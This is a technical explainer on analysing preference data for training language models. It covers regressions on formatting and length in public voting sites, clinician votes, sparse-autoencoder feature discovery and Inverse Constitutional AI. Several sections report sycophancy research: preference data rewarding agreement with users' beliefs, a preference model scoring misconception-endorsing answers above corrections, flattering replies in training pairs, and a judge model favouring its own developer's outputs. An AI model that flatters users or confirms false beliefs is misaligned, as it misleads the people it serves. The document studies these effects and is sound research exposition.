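The largest recent analysis of this kind uses votes from Compar:IA, a public comparison site run by the French government. Anyone can vote without creating an account, and schools and universities use the site widely (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026, *compar:IA*). Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 French-language votes that had a clear winner. They measured only the text users could see when they voted, since 11% of the conversations continued afterwards.

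They measured five kinds of formatting, then added length and seven measures of language, such as readability and sentence length. Every regression also included the strength of each model. The percentages below are increases in the odds of winning when a response is one standard deviation ahead on the feature:

| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
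| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

The last column covers slightly fewer votes (127,092) because some language measures were missing. On those same votes, the estimate for bold fell from 20.4% to 11.0%. In an otherwise even contest, an 11% increase in the odds raises the chance of winning from 50% to 52.6%. The estimate for lists in the last column is too small to distinguish from zero.

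In the full regression, one standard deviation of extra length raised the odds by 8.3%. Vocabulary variety had a larger estimate, 16.8%. Zilinskas and colleagues measured variety as the share of different words in each stretch of 50 words, averaged across the answer. The share of different words in the whole answer had an estimate of −26.3%, but this doesn't mean that users disliked a varied vocabulary, because that share falls as an answer gets longer and repeats common words.

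Adding length and language measures barely improved the predictions. The regression with formatting and model strengths picked the winner in 63.5% of votes. Adding length raised this to 63.7%, and adding the language measures raised it to 64.2%. Zilinskas and colleagues calculated these figures on the same votes they used to fit the weights, so the gain on new votes could be even smaller. With more than 100,000 votes, a regression can very reliably detect a preference for bold text even though bold text changes the outcome of very few votes.

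Including model strengths in the regression lowered the estimate for bold from 29.1% to 11.0% and the estimate for average sentence length from 23.7% to 2.3%. If the models that users like best also write longer sentences, a regression that ignores which model wrote each response will attribute users' preference for those models to sentence length. Developers should therefore record which model wrote each response in a preference pair.

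An average can also hide differences between requests. When Zilinskas and colleagues considered only formatting, code blocks had almost no overall effect. When they sorted the prompts by task, code blocks raised the odds by 13.1% for coding requests and lowered them by 6.1% for writing requests. They sorted the prompts with an unvalidated keyword rule, so the exact numbers are tentative. Bold had a smaller effect in longer conversations (3.1%) than after a single question (15.8%), perhaps because users had more evidence by then. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

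Compar:IA's data has no user identifiers, so a teacher who votes 50 times counts as 50 independent people. This may make the intervals too narrow.

### Clinicians' votes in MedArena

Experts may care less about presentation. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 preferences from clinicians who asked their own medical questions and compared two anonymous answers. The clinicians spent a median of 55 seconds and an average of two and a half minutes on each pair.

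Wu and colleagues used the same relative differences as LMSYS, and found these weights:

| Feature | Weight | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 0.631 | 0.297 to 1.008 |
| Lists | −0.399 | −0.751 to −0.053 |
| Length | 0.118 | −0.073 to 0.322 |
| Citations | 0.113 | −0.096 to 0.316 |
| Headings | 0.085 | −0.057 to 0.219 |

On these numbers, an answer one standard deviation ahead on bold text alone would win 65% of comparisons with otherwise equal answers, while one ahead on lists alone would win only 40%. Clinicians seem unlikely to love bold text and dislike lists that much, and the way Wu and colleagues counted lists may partly explain the result. They describe counting a list item wherever a hyphen or an asterisk comes before a space. In markdown, the usual format for such answers, bold text ends with two asterisks, often followed by a space. If their code followed that rule literally,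 it would have counted many bold phrases as list items too. The two features would then overlap heavily, and regressions on overlapping features often produce large weights with opposite signs. An answer one standard deviation ahead on both would win only about 56% of the time.

Preferred answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters compared with 3,804 for the others. The clinicians may have cared about length as much as the general public did, but 1,571 votes are too few to tell. The interval for length runs up to 0.322, which includes the 0.249 that LMSYS found for Chatbot Arena's users. Wu and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that length doesn't contribute meaningfully once the regression accounts for other features.

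Clinicians gave a written reason for 153 of their choices. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, about a fifth concerned accuracy, and about a tenth concerned references or current guidelines.

### Looking factual and being correct

Citations, exact figures and a confident tone are markers of factuality, meaning features that readers associate with accuracy. To measure accuracy itself, someone has to check the claims. For example, one clinician complained that an answer cited a reference that didn't exist, but a script that counts citations would have counted it the same as a real one.

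Hosking and colleagues showed in 2023 how far the errors people report can differ from the errors an answer contains. They told language models to answer in an authoritative or cautious tone, or gave them no special instruction. Crowdworkers then looked for errors in the answers without seeing these instructions, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

| Instruction to the model | Answers crowdworkers marked as having factual errors | Answers the researchers marked |
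|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative tone | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious tone | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, but Hosking and colleagues found the most errors there when they checked for themselves. They checked only 300 answers across five kinds of instruction, so their error rates are rough, and they knew the purpose of the study. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. They left refusals out of this comparison, but the remaining cautious answers were often shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

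Overall quality ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive an answer seemed, and factual errors lowered the ratings much less than refusals did. So if confidence predicts the label, the confident answers weren't necessarily more accurate. Where possible, the regression should include a separate accuracy score from someone who has looked up the claims, though that score's weight will still be low if annotators missed the errors.

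### The sycophancy regression

Sharma and colleagues used this approach in 2023 to find out whether preference data rewards sycophancy. They used GPT-4 to score 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset on features including truthfulness, politeness, humour, assertiveness and agreement with the user.

They fitted a Bayesian logistic regression, which starts with an assumption about the weights and updates it using the data. They assumed that each weight was probably close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative. This keeps the regression from giving large weights to features on weak evidence.

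The regression predicted 71.3% of 1,000 held-out choices, and a preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%. The margin of error on 1,000 choices is about 3 percentage points, so the two did about equally well. But some of the features, such as being "better written" or "more relevant", are close to judgments of overall quality. The regression's accuracy may therefore come partly from GPT-4's scores on those features reflecting which response it judged better overall.

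No feature had a large effect. Having a feature that the other response lacked changed the chance of winning by up to about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%, which is a 27% increase in the odds. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though assertiveness was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped a response win.

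A response may agree with the user because the user is right, which isn't sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues measure sycophancy only on prompts where the user has signalled a false belief. Restricting preference pairs to such prompts would show whether annotators reward agreement even when the user is wrong.

Sharma and colleagues asked GPT-4 separately about beliefs the user stated and beliefs the user implied. The two features overlapped too much for their individual weights to be reliable, so the researchers reported the combined effect. This is often sensible when features overlap. For example, a developer who can't separate the effects of headings and lists can still learn how much annotators like structured answers.

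### Is a preference for length a bias?

Developers often treat length as a bias to remove. Length had by far the largest weight of any style feature in Chatbot Arena, and a model can easily score higher by writing more without becoming more useful. For this reason, AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which a language model picks the better answer, has a length-controlled version.

But a longer answer may be better because it is more complete. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that explains its steps is both longer and more useful. The clinicians' interest in depth and detail also suggests this, as does an experiment by Sharma and colleagues that tested Claude 2's preference model on common misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user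 was wrong, it usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, although it still scored lower 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. People wrote the bare corrections and a language model wrote the explanations, so length wasn't the only difference.

If presentation were purely a bias, adjusting for it should make a ranking agree better with tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this for 38 models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The unadjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with the index. Adjusting for formatting lowered it to 0.703, and also adjusting for length and language lowered it to 0.635. Both declines could be due to chance, but there was no sign of improvement.

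The value of extra length also depends on how long the answer already is. When Zilinskas and colleagues split the votes by answer length, a standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of being chosen by 44.6% among shorter answers and by 6.3% among longer ones. Hosking and colleagues found that ratings rose with length until answers began to repeat themselves. This suggests that people want enough detail, which a single weight on length can't represent. A developer could fit separate weights for short and long answers, or add a squared term to let the effect level off.

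None of these regressions can separate useful detail from padding, because both add tokens. They therefore don't show whether annotators would still choose the longer answer if the extra text added no new information. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend experiments that vary the presentation while keeping the content fixed.

### Features missing from the list

A proxy such as citations can take a lot of the weight that belongs to an unmeasured feature. Suppose annotators care about accuracy, with a weight of 1 for an accurate answer over an inaccurate one, and don't care about citations at all. Now take the pairs in which only one response has a citation. Suppose that response is the more accurate one in 60% of them, equally accurate in 30% and less accurate in 10%. It will win

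0.6 × 73% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.1 × 27% = 62%

of the time. A regression that includes citations but not accuracy will give citations a weight of about 0.47. Collecting more pairs will only narrow the interval around 0.47, so the developer will become more confident in the wrong conclusion. Adding an accuracy score would bring the weight on citations down to zero.

Adding features can also hide a real preference. If annotators like long answers because they are thorough, adding a thoroughness score may reduce the weight on length to almost nothing. That weight would correctly estimate how much length matters among equally thorough answers, but it wouldn't mean that annotators choose long and short answers equally often.

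Sharma and colleagues tested how much their results depended on their list of features by removing one feature at a time and refitting the regression. Individual weights changed, but the overall pattern held. This check is useful, but it only covers features on the list, which did not include word count. Features such as conciseness and thoroughness would have captured some of the effect of length, but perhaps not all of it.

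A developer can find missing features by reading the pairs where the regression gives the rejected response a high probability of being preferred. If annotators keep choosing short answers without citations when the regression predicts the opposite, the developer can look for what else those answers have in common and add it to the list. It is best to test the new feature on pairs that weren't used to find it.

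## Discovering features without a list, using sparse autoencoders

Reading the pairs that a regression gets wrong can reveal a missing feature, but it is slow, and people tend to notice the features they already suspected. For example, few developers would think to check whether annotators reject answers that mention the environment, but in one large dataset the annotators usually do. A program can search thousands of pairs for regular differences between the two responses, and a language model can then name those differences. Movva and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tried this on seven preference datasets.

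### Turning text into readable units

An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so "How do I reset my password?" should be closer to "I can't log in" than to a recipe for soup. Movva and colleagues used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which represents each text with 1,536 numbers.

Subtracting response B's embedding from response A's largely cancels out what the two responses share, such as their topic, and gives 1,536 numbers that describe how they differ. A logistic regression can predict choices from these numbers, but people can't interpret its weights because each number usually reflects a mixture of many properties. Learning that annotators like a high value in position 212 wouldn't help anyone write a rubric.

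A sparse autoencoder re-expresses the 1,536 numbers as a few active units, many of which a person can describe. Its encoder calculates a value for each unit and sets all but the strongest few to zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original numbers from the values that are left. For an embedding difference d,

z = strongest(W_enc d + b_enc)

d̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

where z holds the units' values and d̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to make the squared error between d and d̂ as small as possible.

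Suppose an embedding has only three numbers and the difference is (0.3, −0.2, 0.5). One unit, which responds to formatting, contributes its value times (0.6, 0, 0.8). Another, which responds to refusals, contributes its value times (0, 1, 0). If the encoder gives them values of 0.5 and −0.2, and the constants are zero, the decoder returns

0.5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) − 0.2 × (0, 1, 0) = (0.3, −0.2, 0.4).

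The squared error is only 0.01, and the two values are easy to interpret: A has more formatting, and B is more of a refusal.

Allowing only a few units to be active for each pair helps make them readable, because reconstruction then works best when each unit captures a difference that recurs across many pairs. Training uses no labels, so the units describe how responses differ, including in ways annotators may not care about.

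Movva and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each dataset, with 32 units of which about four are active on an average pair. The limit applies to a whole batch, so for 100 pairs the encoder keeps the 400 strongest values. A pair of very different responses might use seven units, and a pair of similar ones only two. Units can also take negative values, which show that response B has more of the feature. Allowing only positive values, as many autoencoders do, produced redundant units, such as one for "A has more lists" and another for "B has more lists". The training objective also makes the first eight units reconstruct the difference on their own as well as with the other 24, which encourages a mixture of broad and specific features.

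### Naming the units and measuring preferences

To name a unit, Movva and colleagues took five pairs from the top 5% of its values and asked GPT-5 what distinguished the two responses. They repeated this with different pairs to get five candidate descriptions. GPT-5-mini then read 300 held-out pairs on which the unit was active and judged whether each description fitted response A better (+1), response B better (−1) or neither (0). A description's fidelity is the correlation between these scores and the unit's values. They kept the candidate with the highest fidelity, and discarded the unit if that correlation wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of units.

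A unit can pass this test with a weak correlation. With 300 pairs and 32 units, a correlation of about 0.18 would be significant, though it would account for only 3% of the variation in the unit's values. Across the seven datasets, 160 of the 224 units passed.

Only the last step uses the labels. For each unit, they fitted a logistic regression with its value z and the difference in word count ℓ:

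P(A over B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ).

They also reported each effect as a change in win rate, which is easier to read than β. This is A's predicted chance of winning when A has more of the feature minus its chance when B does, with the difference in length held fixed. If the order of the responses doesn't matter, a change of −31 percentage points means that the response with more of the feature wins about 34.5% of the time and the other wins 65.5%. It doesn't mean that a response's chance falls from 50% to 19%. By this method, 98 of the 160 described features predicted the choice.

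Each regression includes only one unit and response length, so two overlapping units can both get credit for the same preference. The regressions also don't adjust for which language model wrote each response, so some of the effects may be too large, as they were in the French votes before that adjustment.

### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues measured the regression's predictions with AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUC is the probability that the regression gives A a higher chance of winning in a randomly chosen pair that A won than in a randomly chosen pair that B won. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

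A regression on all 32 units had an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters. The paper reports that the units achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, while a regression on the full 1,536-number embedding differences achieved 77%. So most of the shortfall came from using embeddings and a simple regression instead of a fine-tuned model, and compressing the differences into 32 units added relatively little to it.

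The results varied widely between datasets. The units achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement on Chatbot Arena and 77% on PRISM, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. Movva and colleagues suggest that simple rules explain some datasets less well than others. But Sharma and colleagues' regression on GPT-4's scores roughly matched a large preference model on part of HH-RLHF, so embeddings may miss something in that dataset that a language model can detect by reading the responses.

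Movva and colleagues also filtered out most questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, so we can learn little from these features about how much annotators value a correct solution.

### What the seven datasets reward

Some of the largest effects concerned refusals and formatting:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs where active |
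|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 | 27% |
| PRISM | Gives an informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgment | +44 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't express opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
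| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit (SHP) | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| Tulu 3 mixture | Gives a short, minimal response | −34 | 42% |

Preferences about refusals conflict between Chatbot Arena and the two safety datasets. Movva and colleagues read the Chatbot Arena pairs with the strongest refusal values and found that one response had correctly refused a toxic request, while the other had often complied. Users overwhelmingly chose the response that complied. In PKU-SafeRLHF, complying lowers a response's chance of being chosen about as much as refusing does in Chatbot Arena. If a developer pooled equal numbers of pairs from these two datasets, the average effect of refusing could be near zero.

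Units from separate autoencoders don't match each other, so to compare datasets, Movva and colleagues chose some general descriptions and had GPT-5-mini score 10,000 random pairs from each dataset on those descriptions. They then fitted the same kind of regression. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. Users of Chatbot Arena strongly preferred an informal tone, while PRISM's annotators strongly disliked it. A critical stance that emphasised negative consequences raised the win rate on Reddit but lowered it on Community Alignment.

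Annotators also disagree within the same dataset. Community Alignment identifies its annotators, so Movva and colleagues could estimate a separate weight for each of the more active ones. The preference between prose and lists varied most. The weight on prose averaged −0.37 across annotators, with a standard deviation of 0.42, and an estimated 18% of them prefer prose.

How developers sample responses determines which of these preferences a dataset can measure. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked annotators to start conversations about values, but PRISM sampled responses from 21 language models with a lot of randomness, while Community Alignment asked one model for four responses with diverse values. PRISM's features mostly concern tone, style and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment's features concern content, such as luxury, tradition, community or technology.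 None of its 31 described features is about refusing, so developers can learn little about refusals from its labels.

### Why the prompt matters

The result for sustainability probably reflects annotators' dislike of irrelevant advice. One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response recommended renting or buying second-hand because sustainability should come first. Another user wanted help building a website and got advice about hosting companies that run on renewable energy. Hostility to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of Community Alignment's annotators identify as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these pairs might still learn to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it.

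A single weight has the same problem with refusals. Suppose that exactly one response refuses in 200 pairs, half of which involve dangerous requests. Here are three possible sets of annotators:

| Annotators | Refusal wins, dangerous requests | Refusal wins, harmless requests | Refusal wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want refusals only when a request is dangerous | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 50% |
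| Have no preference | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 50% |
| Want refusals only when a request is harmless | 10 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 50% |

A regression on refusal alone gives a weight of zero in all three cases. To distinguish them, it needs a term that multiplies refusal by whether the request is dangerous. Adding this term is easy when somebody already suspects the feature, but it is harder to find which of thousands of combinations of prompt and response features matter.

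In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) developed two ways to search for features that distinguish chosen from rejected responses. Both use activations, the numbers a language model calculates internally as it processes each token. Their sparse autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B has about 65,000 units, and on average 128 are active per token. They applied it to Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs. Dolci's developers made the labels largely with an LLM judge and rules about which model's response to prefer, so the features may not reflect what people want.

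The prompt-conditioned search starts from a type of request:

1. Record how strongly each unit responds to the prompt, and how much more strongly it responds to the chosen response than to the rejected one.
2. Group units that respond to the same prompts. Separately, group units whose differences between the chosen and rejected responses rise and fall together.
3. For each prompt group, select the prompts that activate it most strongly.
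4. Compare the average response difference on those prompts with the average on all the others.

In the refusal example, a pair scores +1 if the chosen response refuses and −1 if the rejected one does. When annotators want refusals only for dangerous requests, the average score is +0.8 for dangerous requests and −0.8 for harmless ones, so the search returns a difference of 1.6. The difference is 0 if annotators have no preference and −1.6 if they want the opposite. A developer can then keep the signal that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and correct any signal that trains it to refuse ordinary requests for advice.

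The feature-conditioned search starts from something in the responses, such as refusal wording, and looks for the parts of the dataset where it is preferred. Bhalla and colleagues first sorted the pairs into 512 groups according to which features appear in either response. They ignored which response was chosen at this stage, because if they had grouped the pairs by the difference between chosen and rejected responses, finding such a difference within a group would only have repeated the grouping rule. They then counted, for each of 814 clusters of units, whether more units were active on the chosen or the rejected response, and compared pairs inside a group with pairs outside it. This comparison matters because chosen responses may be longer throughout the dataset, which would activate more units of every kind.

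The 512 groups and 814 clusters give 416,768 combinations, and some will look important by chance. Bhalla and colleagues split the data in half and kept only effects with the same sign in both halves. Noise would pass this check about half the time, so it helps that they also ranked each combination by the smaller of its effects in the two halves. A high rank is a reason to read the pairs, but it doesn't by itself establish that a preference exists.

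The feature-conditioned search mostly found widespread patterns, such as formatting and stock refusal phrases. It also found pairs that would teach a model to comply with unsafe requests. The prompt-conditioned search found rarer problems, including flattering replies to speculative physics questions, fan fiction on questionable themes and unnecessary links in answers about sensitive topics. These prompt groups often make up only around 0.1% of the data, or about 260 pairs, so a regression on the whole dataset would probably miss them. Bhalla and colleagues then trained models on Dolci and found that the predicted changes correlated with the actual ones, especially for the feature-conditioned search.

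### What LLM judges prefer

The same methods work when a language model supplies the labels. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge 27,734 pairs from Community Alignment, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. Because each judge labelled all three datasets, the researchers could train one autoencoder on the combined pairs.

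They compared Movva and colleagues' design with four alternatives. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the embedding differences vary most, without limiting how many can be active at once. The supervised methods first train a neural network to predict the judge's choice, then look for features inside that network. Every method produced 32 features.

| Method | Features with a description that passed | AUC across the three judges |
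|---|---|---|
| PCA on embedding differences | 4 | 0.63–0.67 |
| Sparse autoencoder, 32 units | 18 | 0.61–0.66 |
| Sparse autoencoder, most predictive 32 of 128 units | 7–17 | 0.63–0.67 |
| Supervised PCA | 0–4 | 0.81–0.84 |
| Supervised sparse autoencoder | 4–6 | 0.81–0.84 |

The autoencoder with 32 units produced more than four times as many describable features as PCA and predicted judgments almost as well. The supervised methods predicted far better, but people could describe few of their features. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that the relationship between embedding differences and judgments isn't linear. But the supervised networks also received the prompt, which the unsupervised methods did not, so part of their advantage may come from learning that a feature helps on some requests and hurts on others.

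The described features show some differences between judges and people. All three judges favoured concrete structures and measurable processes over flexibility and uncertainty, while people leaned the other way. Claude and GPT-5.1 chose responses that fulfilled inappropriate or harmful requests about 6 points less often than people did. GPT-5.1 also chose responses from OpenAI's models 12 points more often than people did, which could be a bias towards text like its own. But in about a quarter of the cases where only GPT-5.1 preferred the OpenAI response, the feature for harmful requests was active, so some of the difference may reflect a preference for safer answers.

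Wedgwood and colleagues also compared GPT-5.1 with Reddit users on legal and academic advice. Reddit users favoured legal advice that pointed to outside resources or encouraged people to act for themselves, while GPT-5.1 was more cautious. These results need checking because the two agreed on only about 30% of pairs, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Either GPT-5.1's preferences are nearly the opposite of Reddit users', or there was an error in the labels or in how agreement was counted.

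### Choosing the inputs and the number of units

Embeddings take less computation because they need only one list of numbers per response, and they work on text from any model, including one whose internal activations are unavailable. But a single list may lose a detail such as one invented citation. Activations show which tokens a unit responds to, and they come from a model like the one the developer will train, so they may better indicate what that model could learn.

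He, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* that training autoencoders on activations is expensive and that few are openly available. They released a set for three sizes of the Qwen3 model, but developers who use other models may have to train their own.

An autoencoder for activations also needs far more units, because it must represent almost anything a text might contain. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) uses 16,384 for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. An autoencoder for embedding differences only has to represent how two answers to the same prompt differ. When Movva and colleagues tried more than 32 units, or allowed more to be active at once, the features became more redundant and harder to describe, with little gain in accuracy. They chose the number of units by looking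 for low redundancy and many units with valid descriptions. A dataset with more varied prompts may need more units, and one with very long responses may need more active units per pair.

Adding the prompt's text to the embeddings may not improve prediction. Movva and colleagues embedded each prompt together with its response and found no consistent improvement. They suggest this is because responses often reveal what the user asked for, as when an answer begins by mentioning a trip to Rome for under $1,000. Much of the prompt's contribution may also cancel out in the subtraction. Either way, a regression with one weight per feature can't represent a preference that reverses between dangerous and harmless requests. A developer could group the prompts by topic and fit separate weights for each group, which would capture some of what Bhalla and colleagues' prompt-conditioned search does.

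### When the features mislead

A short description can miss what a unit responds to. On Reddit, a unit described as "provides long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" raises the win rate by 29 points, while one described as "provides detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations" lowers it by 10 points. Someone writing a rubric from the descriptions alone would have to guess which to follow. The two units presumably respond to different things, which a reader could try to identify by looking at pairs with high, middling and low values of each. Three outside researchers found all 47 of the features they reviewed clear enough to apply, but they were judging the wording of the descriptions, not their accuracy.

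Descriptions of units in a language model's activations can be even vaguer. *SparseRM* (2025) selects units from Gemma-2-9b-it that distinguish preferred from rejected answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The units' descriptions, from the public catalogue Neuronpedia, include "Negation or disagreement" and "WRONG, untrue remarks". *SparseRM* takes such units as evidence that the model internally judges whether statements are correct. But truthful answers to these questions often deny a popular belief, so a unit that responds only to words of denial would also predict which answer is preferred.

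Sometimes several units each capture part of what a person would consider one feature. For Chatbot Arena, separate units represent refusing a request (−31 points), giving a generic one-sentence refusal (−8) and using cautious, noncommittal framing (−21). A developer who looked only at the one-sentence refusals would badly underestimate how much users dislike being refused. The problem grows with the number of units. An autoencoder with 65,000 units might have one for bold text in web pages and another for bold text in scientific documents. Bhalla and colleagues therefore group units that tend to be active together before testing them. However, grouping too broadly can combine features such as bold text and tables when a developer wants to change only one of them.

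Retraining the autoencoder may also change the features, because training starts from random weights. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which autoencoders trained on the same data from different starting points learned substantially different features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues also trained autoencoders on activations from up to 50 million tokens and looked for each feature in a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million. For one design on the Gemma-2-2B model, only 2% of features had a strict match after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Yet even the 5-million-token versions reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference, so a good reconstruction is weak evidence that another training run would find the same features.

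The unmatched features may still describe something real, just as we can correctly describe a position on a map by how far north and east it is, or by how far north-east and north-west. Ghosh and colleagues report other work suggesting that an autoencoder's unstable features lie within groups of directions that do recur across training runs, and that these features contribute little to predictions. But the choice of directions matters for a rubric, because a developer would write different criteria from different features. One training run might produce a unit for formality and a unit for length, while the next produces a unit for "long and formal" and a unit for "long and casual".

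Ghosh and colleagues studied autoencoders with thousands of units, so their percentages may not apply to one with 32. A small autoencoder takes little compute to train, so a developer can train it several times from different starting points, match the units by how similarly they respond to the same pairs, and give more weight to those that recur. For the most important features, the developer can also have an LLM judge score new pairs directly from each feature's description, as Movva and colleagues did to compare datasets. If the scores still predict which response was preferred, the finding no longer depends on which units a particular training run produced.

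## Asking a language model to state the reasons as principles

A developer can also show a language model a preference pair and ask why the annotator chose one response over the other. For the onion pair, it might suggest that the annotator wanted more detail or a source. But these are guesses, and reading 10,000 of them is no easier than reading 10,000 pairs. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reduces them to a short list by treating this as a compression problem.

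In constitutional AI, a training method, a language model judges responses using a written list of principles known as a constitution. A principle is a one-sentence rule for choosing between responses, such as "select the more polite response". Findeis and colleagues went in the opposite direction, from the choices to the list. They looked for the constitution c that maximises

agreement(original labels, labels from an LLM judge using c), where c has at most n principles.

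Agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge and the annotator choose the same response. The limit on n matters because a list with one principle for every pair could reproduce all the labels without explaining anything.

### The five steps

1. Show a language model each pair and its label, and ask for rules of ten words or fewer that might explain the choice.
2. Convert the rules to embeddings and group the similar ones, since many pairs produce nearly the same rule.
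3. Keep one rule from each group at random.
4. Have an LLM judge apply each rule to each pair without seeing the label. It answers A, B or "not applicable".
5. Discard rules that don't help to reproduce the labels or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, rank the rest, and keep the top n.

Findeis and colleagues mostly used five principles. On one synthetic dataset, agreement rose from 52% with one principle to 87% with five and 90% with ten.

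Testing and filtering the principles mattered most. When the researchers picked principles at random instead, average agreement on their three synthetic datasets fell from 84–92% to 31–69%. Most of the model's suggestions were therefore of little use until the researchers had filtered them using the labels.

### How the ranking works

The ranking uses the number of pairs a principle gets right minus the number it gets wrong. Suppose we test two principles on 100 pairs:

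| Principle | Right | Wrong | Not applicable | Accuracy when it applies | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | 30 | 71% | 30 |
| B | 14 | 1 | 85 | 93% | 13 |

A ranks first, even though B is far more accurate when it applies. This makes sense if the goal is to reproduce as many labels as possible. A judge who follows A and tosses a coin when it doesn't apply will match 50 + 15 = 65 labels on average, compared with 14 + 42.5 = 56.5 for B. The expected number of matches is always 50 plus half the net score, so ranking single principles by either measure gives the same order. B's accuracy is also less certain because it is based on only 15 pairs. Its 95% interval is about 70% to 99%, compared with 60% to 81% for A.

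But the ranking is weak evidence of which principle matters more when both apply. In a logistic regression on one principle at a time, A would have a weight of log(50 / 20) = 0.92 and B a weight of log(14 / 1) = 2.64. If they favour different responses, B is the better guide. A rule about dangerous requests might resemble B, because it applies rarely but usually determines the choice when it does. If it applied to only 8 pairs, step 5 would discard it even if it were right every time. Such rules may fit better in prompt-specific rubrics, which a later section covers.

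The same thing happens in real data. On PRISM, a principle favouring the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to 97% of pairs and was right on 58% of those, for a net score of about 15 per 100 pairs. A principle favouring numbered lists was right on 72% of the pairs it applied to, but it applied to only 18% of pairs, so its net score was about 8.

Another weakness is that the ranking scores each principle separately. If C rewords A and has a net score of 28, a list of two principles will contain A and C, although B would probably add more. Grouping similar principles reduces this problem. Findeis and colleagues also suggest that using regression to weight the principles would be a promising extension.

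### What the first experiments found

The original experiments used GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, which are now old models. Each experiment compared a judge using the constitution with a default judge, which was asked to pick the better response without the constitution.

| Labels | Judge | Default | With constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, arbitrary tastes | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 38% | 87% |
| Synthetic, ordinary preferences | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100% | 92% |
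| Synthetic, ordinary preferences flipped | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0% | 84% |
| AlpacaEval, original (65 test pairs) | GPT-4o | 73% | 68% |
| AlpacaEval, flipped (65 test pairs) | GPT-4o | 27% | 66% |
| AlpacaEval, flipped (324 test pairs) | GPT-4o | 34% | 61% |

"Flipped" means the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses. Each synthetic dataset had 30 pairs built from three rules, and the researchers tested the constitutions on the same pairs used to generate them. For AlpacaEval, they tested on separate pairs.

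The paper lists the arbitrary tastes as cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry, but the labels probably favoured blue over green. The best constitution favoured blue and still reproduced 97% of the labels, which is hard to explain if a third of them favoured green. If the labels did favour blue, the constitution described them more accurately than the paper did.

How well a constitution works also depends on which model is the judge. GPT-3.5-Turbo reached only 39% on the smaller flipped set with constitutions that GPT-4o wrote. In a separate test with the constitution that did best on the training pairs, GPT-4o reached 70%, while Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku reached 59% and 60%.

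The evidence on individual preferences is much weaker. Findeis and colleagues wrote separate constitutions for two Chatbot Arena users who had labelled 12 and 9 pairs. For the first user, agreement rose from 83% to 93%, a gain of about one pair. One of the principles was to avoid "unrelated commentary on exercise perceptions", which probably describes a single conversation. The study had no held-out pairs to test whether the principle applied to anything else.

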